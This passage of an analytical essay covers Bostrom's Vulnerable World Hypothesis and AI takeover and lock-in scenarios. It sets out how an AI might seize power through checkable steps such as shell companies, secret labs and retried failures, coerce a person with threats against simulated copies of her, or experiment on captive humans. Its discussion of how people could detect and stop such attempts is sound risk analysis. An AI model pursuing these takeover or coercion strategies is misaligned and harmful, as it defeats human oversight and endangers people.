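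In 1954, American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would release 4 to 8 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) uses the case to show how an invention could cause disaster by accident. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it.

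His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

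- *Weak policing.* States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something illegal, even if more than 99% of people strongly oppose it.
- *Weak global governance.* No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- *Varied motives.* Many people and states act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

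Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, there would be about 8,000 potential attackers today. He considers four remedies. One, stopping all invention, would be unrealistic and so harmful that he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Another, changing people's motives, would help only a little. Suppose the number of willing attackers needed for devastation is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. Halving the number of attackers would then prevent disaster in only log₁₀ 2 ÷ 5, or about 6%, of cases.

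The remaining remedies are much stronger policing and global governance. To illustrate the first, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers send police or drones when necessary. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Such policing would do little to stop two nuclear powers from attacking each other, so he adds global governance.

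This is a serious challenge to anyone who values an open future without qualification. The freedoms Hayek defended for their unforeseeable benefits can also cause harms that nobody foresees. Bostrom's remedy is also meant to keep invention going by making it safe. It is outcome control in the sense used here, since it rules out a few terrible outcomes and leaves the rest open. However, the authorities would have to watch almost everything to rule out those few.

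### Objections to Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true or say whether the remedies would be worth their drawbacks. He warns that people under constant observation might become bland and conventional, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow experiments with alternatives. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he counted a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could overthrow as an existential risk in itself.

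The main criticism is that measures to prevent a catastrophe could do more harm than the risk they address. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, calls this "response risk". The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* reaches a similar conclusion. In replies to commenters, its author argues that surveillance is neither necessary, because cheap vaccines or protective equipment might stop an engineered virus, nor sufficient, because a state that could stop a pandemic might have other priorities. One commenter answers that a black ball is by definition something ordinary protection can't stop. That is correct, but the definition doesn't show that such a technology exists, and the case for surveillance depends on whether one does.

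In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses the name Friendly World Hypothesis for the opposite possibility, that even in the semi-anarchic condition, no technology is at all likely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. He takes the Vulnerable World Hypothesis seriously because a danger can stay hidden until people understand the science. In his example, a planet has magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Fire would be almost unknown there, yet one hot enough spark with a little oxygen might set the whole surface alight. He looks for ways to steer technology towards protection while keeping most of the benefits of liberal institutions.

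Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes looking into the urn first by mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another. A rough map could show which research to avoid, but people might learn how to make the black balls from a map detailed enough to identify them all. He also argues that totalitarian control creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation. His central example is a character in a novel by Liu Cixin, so the evidence is thin. The possibility still matters because, by the arithmetic above, ten times as many attackers would bring disaster in another 20% of cases if the monitoring failed.

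### The hope that an AI would find people interesting

When Elon Musk launched his company xAI in 2023, he said that an AI that tried to understand the universe would be good for people, because a universe with humanity in it is more interesting than one without. Detailed defences of this idea are rare. A post on a personal blog, *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?*, gives one:

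1. Any intelligence relies on a simplified model of the world, so its predictions will sometimes fail.
2. It needs to know where they fail.
3. Data from its own simulations can't show this reliably, because they contain the same mistakes.
4. People act independently of the model and often do things it doesn't expect.
5. A superintelligence would therefore have a use for people.

This version doesn't require the AI to be curious for its own sake, since almost any goal is easier to reach with an accurate model. The third step is also sound, as the foresters' neglect of the soil showed. The weak point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth, because unpredictable things are not always informative.

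### Curiosity as progress in compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a precise account of curiosity. An observer who finds a pattern in her observations can store them in fewer bits. Schmidhuber's curious agent gets a reward equal to the saving:

reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Suppose she watches three coins tossed a thousand times each. The table leaves out the few bits she needs to describe each coin itself.

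| Coin | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads, as she already knew | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Heads 90% of the time, though she assumed it was fair | 1,000 | about 470 | about 530 |

Full regularity and pure noise are equally dull. The biased coin interests her only while she is learning its bias. Afterwards each toss still carries almost half a bit of surprise, but she gets no further reward.

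An AI with this kind of curiosity would value people for what it could still learn about them, and would have no interest in behaviour that depended on irreducible noise. The psychology model Centaur predicted people's choices 0.18 bits better on average than earlier models. Such an AI would be interested in that gain, and in the remaining error only if it could reduce that too. People keep changing, and new art, slang and science might supply new patterns for a long time, but a superintelligence would learn them quickly.

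### The noisy television

Many curious AI agents have a simpler reward, the size of their own prediction errors. This encourages them to explore, because they predict badly in places they haven't visited. This reward fails when something stays unpredictable forever. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. The agent could always get more reward by changing the channel, which greatly slowed its progress towards the exit. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*.

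Rewarding progress instead of error avoids the trap in principle, because an agent makes no progress on random channels. In practice, an agent that isn't improving may be unable to distinguish noise from a pattern it hasn't found yet, such as the output of a pseudo-random generator.

This problem weakens the hope that a curious AI would value people, whichever kind of curiosity it has. If it values raw surprise, a small quantum device can produce millions of random bits a second, far more than a person can by making choices. If it values progress in understanding, people become less valuable to it as it comes to understand them.

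### Goals, costs and treatment

An AI might seek information, including information about people, only when it helped with its other goals. Much of what it could learn from watching people would mainly help it predict people, which it would not need to do if they were gone. Some of that knowledge might still be useful more widely, for example in predicting other evolved species, if it ever met any.

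Even a curious AI might find sources of information that require fewer resources than studying humans does. The blog post acknowledges that its argument would fail if an AI could simulate people accurately with few resources. Chaos in the brain would prevent an AI from copying a particular person exactly, but an AI studying human nature might need only typical examples. It could also study mathematics, which may never run out of new patterns, or design creatures that teach it more than humans do.

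A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* hopes that trade would protect people, since a less productive partner can still be worth trading with. Another replies that this ignores the resources people use. If the matter and energy that support one human could support another Mind, the Minds would produce more, including more information, by replacing the human.

Finally, an AI that kept people as a source of data could still treat them very badly. It might not need many of them. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate how common most kinds of behaviour are to within about one percentage point, so the other eight billion would add little, unless the AI wanted their rare inventions. It also wouldn't have to leave the sample free. Scientists learn more from experiments than from watching, and an AI that wanted to know how people respond to hunger, isolation or war could subject them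 to those conditions.

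## What limits on prediction mean for AI takeover and lock-in

An AI could experiment on people like this only if nobody could stop it. Some writers fear an AI takeover, in which an AI seizes power against everyone's will. Others fear that whoever controls advanced AI could lock in a society's direction for millions of years. Limits on prediction make some of these scenarios far-fetched but hardly affect others.

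### Plans that need long forecasts

AI Impacts rejects the story in which an AI gets its factories built by changing one listener's tone of voice and setting off a long chain of events. But it adds that few people's views on AI risk depend on such stories.

A takeover could instead consist of steps whose results the AI can check. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, suggest it might involve setting up companies to earn money, winning political campaigns in several countries, and building laboratories in secret. An AI would learn within months whether a company was making money and could start another if it wasn't, so it would not need to forecast the company's performance years ahead. A secret laboratory is riskier because a single inspection could end the plan.

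Causing destruction may take even less foresight. Nobody can predict who will infect whom in an epidemic, but an attacker who only wanted many people to fall ill wouldn't need to know. An AI with a harmless goal could also cause a disaster it hadn't foreseen, and poor prediction would make this more likely.

AI Impacts also doubts a scenario in which an AI tells a woman that it is simulating many copies of her in exactly her situation and will torture them unless she obeys. She gives in because she can't tell whether she is a copy. AI Impacts objects that the AI would need very good copies, which chaos in the brain may rule out. However, the threat could work with copies that don't behave exactly as she does, as long as they can't tell that they are copies. She might also obey even if the AI was bluffing.

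AI Impacts calls the gap between human skill and the best possible skill *headroom*. Noughts and crosses has almost none, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess has plenty, and computers have been ahead of the best humans since 1997. Chaos leaves little headroom for planning shots in pinball. A takeover would require many different skills, and chaos would limit an AI's advantage in only some of them.

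### Fragile plans and corrected plans

Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of working, whatever happens in the others. If the AI has to carry out the whole plan without correcting anything, its chance of success is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Now suppose it notices each failure and can try that step once more. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a 1% chance, so the plan succeeds with probability

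(1 − 0.1²)¹⁰ = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

Correction matters even more in longer plans. A hundred-step plan has about a 0.003% chance of success without retries, 37% with one retry per step, and 90% with two.

These figures assume that the AI notices every failure, can recover from it, and has the same 90% chance of success on the second attempt. They also assume that failures are independent. If several steps rely on the same false belief, a second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first.

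The most doubtful assumption is that opponents learn nothing. In 65% of cases, at least one step fails on the first attempt, so the AI usually succeeds only after a failure that someone could have noticed. The table shows how much the result for ten steps depends on what happens after a failure.

| After a failed step | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| No second attempt | 35% |
| Second attempt has a 90% chance | 90% |
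| Second attempt has a 50% chance because opponents are on guard | 60% |
| Half of failures end the plan; the rest allow a second attempt with a 90% chance | 57% |

People can therefore make a takeover much harder without predicting the AI's plan. They can look for failed attempts, warn one another, and stop an AI that is caught once from trying again. This works only if they notice in time and can still act.

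### Humans with AI against an AI

Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant contest is between an AI and people who also have AI. In their terms, a *short-term* goal is to produce something that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or software. A *long-term* goal calls for a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried it out, such as a plan for a company's next ten years. They accept that powerful AIs with long-term goals may exist, but doubt that such AIs would be much more powerful than people helped by AIs that have only short-term goals.

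Barak and Edelman's main reason is that intelligence has diminishing returns over longer periods. A sophisticated forecast does much better than a simple rule of thumb over short periods, but its advantage shrinks as uncertainty grows. They therefore expect an AI engineer to do far better than an unaided human engineer, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one with AI advisers.

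Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term strategy is hard to learn. In *reinforcement learning*, an AI tries different actions and receives a reward when it succeeds. If every step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps and earns a reward, so the AI has little to learn from. A chess program can play millions of games and return to any position, but nobody can rerun a company or a war from an earlier point. When they wrote in 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it to train AI systems for computer tasks that take people hours, but those tasks are still far shorter than a strategy that takes years to test.

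Defenders may not need long forecasts either. Barak and Edelman suggest that AI could help people write much more software that is mathematically proven to be secure. Software proven to resist every attack of a certain kind protects its users from those attacks even if they can't predict who will attack or when.

A footnote in Barak and Edelman's own essay gives a reason to doubt that humans would remain useful partners. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would add nothing. So a human's contribution to a mixed team can disappear as the machines improve. This doesn't refute Barak and Edelman, because winning at chess is a short-term goal by their definition.

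### Test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman argue that long-term decisions depend less on intelligence. As evidence, they cite data from Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests. The scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of 5.

| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 |
| Economists | 7.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 |
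| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 |

Politicians and chief executives scored lower than doctors and economists, although the executives earned more. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. The test couldn't have shown this, because one standard deviation is 2 points and those leaders would have needed a score of 11 on a scale that stops at 9. But the averages do show that many leaders scored well below the top of the scale.

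AI Impacts offers another explanation for the scores. If few people are both very intelligent and very charismatic, a company that needs a charismatic leader may settle for a less intelligent one, even though more intelligence would improve its strategy. An AI might not face this trade-off. Barak and Edelman also doubt that intelligence helps much in manipulating people, since a clever adult may still fail to talk a child out of a toy. Experiments in which AI was more persuasive than elite debaters have weakened that claim.

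The table doesn't fit their argument very well. Leaders of large companies scored higher than leaders of small ones, although their decisions affect more people and they probably plan further ahead. One reader also disputed which jobs are long-term. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many executives think mainly about the next quarter.

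We would learn little about a superintelligence even from a better set of scores, because the scores would only compare humans with one another. The data are weak evidence for diminishing returns within the human range and hardly any evidence about returns beyond it.

### How close people are to the limit

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala replies to similar arguments by Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence. Lawrence argues that intelligence must have a limit because no mind can predict with infinite precision, just as no machine can cut metal with infinite precision. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but points out that people may be far from them.

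Sotala's early draft supports this with evidence from forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data, despite having no special expertise in most of the subjects. The professionals must therefore have been well short of the limit of what can be predicted. The draft also cites a paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who describe poker and warfare as uncertain activities in which skill still reliably improves the chances of success.

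The same draft gives a reason to doubt that an AI would become good at every part of a takeover. People develop expertise through practice with quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters get such feedback every day, while intelligence analysts may never learn whether they were right. An AI would have no earlier AI takeovers to learn from, though it could practise some of the skills involved, such as hacking and negotiation.

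In a draft, Sotala concluded that limits on prediction hardly restrict AI in practice, and that an AI might plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks. The summary of the accepted version omits both claims and gives only the conclusion that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. The evidence supports this weaker conclusion much better, since none of it concerns an AI becoming dominant that quickly.

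People plan successfully all the time, so even if chaos is common, it does not make planning impossible. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage over people, a sceptic must show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. Nobody has shown whether many remain to be found.

An AI would only have to outdo people, and a modest advantage might be enough if it compounds. Suppose two investors start with equal amounts, and one earns 20% a year while the other earns 10%. After twenty years, the first has 5.7 times as much as the second. The gap stays small only if rivals copy the better investor's methods, join forces against that investor or take away the gains.

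### Preserving values for a million years

*Lock-in* is a state of society that lasts a very long time because someone actively maintains it. It could result from a takeover, a peaceful agreement, or a government using AI to stay in power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can, would make extreme forms of lock-in technically feasible. They believe it could perfectly preserve detailed descriptions of many different sets of values, and that institutions built on it could competently pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

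Human institutions change partly because their members die and people with different views replace them. Software doesn't have to age, because a computer can copy it exactly and correct any errors in the copies.

Suppose a description of some values takes up a billion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping on any given day. A single copy would be mostly scrambled after a few thousand years. If an institution keeps three copies, compares them daily and restores each bit to the majority value, an error becomes permanent only if at least two copies have the same bit wrong on the same day. The chance of this is about

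3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

for each bit each day. Adding copies makes permanent errors far rarer:

| Number of copies | Expected permanent errors in a million years |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 1.1 million |
| 5 | about 4 |
| 7 | about 0.00001 |

Nine copies would probably last a trillion years without a single permanent error. Each additional pair of copies multiplies the expected time to the first permanent error by roughly 300,000, whereas better measurements extend a chaotic forecast only slowly. The institution doesn't have to predict which bit will flip, because it can correct the error afterwards.

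The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently and that the institution keeps replacing worn-out computers. The institution should also store the copies far apart, so that one fire or flood can't destroy them all.

### What could end a lock-in

Preserving a description of values is easier than making the world conform to it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that institutions could become so stable that only worldwide catastrophes or intelligent action could disrupt them, though both exceptions are important.

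Chaos makes some catastrophes impossible to foresee far in advance. AI Impacts gives the example of solar storms, which arise from turbulence in the Sun's atmosphere. An institution could prepare for them without predicting them, for example by keeping shielded computers in reserve. But to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep its average risk of destruction below about one in 1.4 million per year. Making more copies of its values wouldn't guarantee a risk that low, and no institution has existed long enough to test whether it is achievable.

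Rivals are harder to guard against than random faults. Cosmic rays are very unlikely to flip the same bit in seven copies on the same day, but an enemy who learns how to alter one copy may be able to alter all of them. The institution would therefore need to dominate every rival that might arise, including factions within it.

New situations can make it unclear how a permanent rule applies, and copying the AI that interprets the rule can't solve this problem. Suppose a society permanently adopts the rule that every person has one vote, and later someone finds a way to copy human minds into computers. If a candidate makes a million copies of herself, the rule doesn't settle whether each of them may vote. The society could consult the AI that first interpreted the rule, restarting it from the same stored state for every dispute. This would keep its judgement from drifting, but it would have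 no information about anything that happened after it was stored. Giving it that information might change its judgement, especially if its values weren't stored separately from the rest of its thinking.

The institution might try to avoid such questions by banning the inventions that raise them. Lock-in could then cause the standstill that Hayek feared. How much the institution would have to ban depends on what it wanted to preserve. A permanent ban on one type of weapon could leave most of the future open, while a detailed plan for family life, work and religion would probably require constant interference.

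### An AI that cannot control its own effects

If limits on control make a takeover less likely to succeed, they may seem reassuring. Remmelt Ellen, in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, draws the opposite conclusion from the work of the philosopher Forrest Landry. On this view, even an AI with good intentions would eventually kill everyone, because it couldn't control its own effects on the world. The argument has five steps:

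1. A self-sufficient AI consists of many physical parts that wear out, so it has to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that replace them.
2. These parts affect their surroundings in more ways than the AI can detect and correct.
3. Some of the effects happen to help the parts that cause them to last longer or multiply. Such parts become more common, whether or not the AI wants them to.
4. Machines and people need different conditions. For example, making computer chips requires extreme heat, while the human body must stay near room temperature.
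5. The environment therefore becomes better suited to machines, until people can't survive in it.

This process, which Ellen calls *substrate-needs convergence*, is a form of natural selection and requires no plan. *Lenses of Control* compares it with the better-known idea that an AI would seek survival and resources because they help with almost any goal. In Landry and Ellen's theory, the pressure to expand would also eventually override the AI's original values. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* presents the theory as a challenge to the assumption that a superintelligence without rivals would get whatever it intended, within the limits of physics.

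According to Ellen, Landry estimates that extinction would take less than 500 years. Ellen argues that selection would be fast, partly because factories can reproduce hardware in days or months, while people take decades to reproduce. But the estimate depends heavily on how strong the selection is. If one in a million parts starts with a harmful feature, and such parts multiply 3% a year faster than the others, they make up half of the total after about 470 years. With an advantage of 0.3%, this takes about 4,600 years. If the AI finds and removes these parts faster than they multiply, they never reach half.

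Ellen replies that removing harmful variants can make matters worse in the long run. The AI removes only the variants it can detect, so those it can't detect survive and spread, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind.

### Objections to Landry and Ellen

In the discussion of *The Control Problem*, another post by Ellen, one critic calls the theory a plausible scenario but not a logical necessity. The critic argues that machines could manufacture elsewhere in the solar system, and that intelligent beings can resist a temptation for many generations, as most Hindus in India have done by not eating cows. Ellen answers that a population of machine parts can't collectively decide to leave Earth, and that some would stay behind. This answer assumes that no central intelligence governs the parts, which the critic disputes.

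A critic of *The convergent dynamic we missed* argues that deliberate engineering works much faster than natural selection. Many copies of an AI could check one another's software and shut down any copy that had changed. If the AI discovered that it was still endangering people, it could move its factories to uninhabited planets or turn itself off. If any one of these remedies worked, extinction would not be inevitable.

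Ellen objects that methods for correcting single bits don't work for more ambiguous errors, such as the combined effects of many automated factories. This is a good point, and it also matters for lock-in. A stored bit has a known correct value, but nobody has a perfect copy of the Earth's environment to compare with the real one, so an institution could perfectly preserve the goal of protecting people and still slowly poison them.

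But the AI wouldn't have to track every chemical to notice a problem. It could monitor people's health and look for the cause when more of them fell ill. This is ordinary feedback control, and it fails mainly when the damage becomes visible too late to reverse, as nearly happened in the German spruce forests. In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a critic expects a superintelligence to be better than people at this kind of protection, and notes that the argument fails unless the AI loses control of its own systems.

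Landry and Ellen therefore give a good reason to worry about slow side effects that nobody measures, but they don't show that extinction is certain. Ellen replies that restricting AI development is justified if the problem is unsolvable in practice, even if it isn't logically unsolvable.
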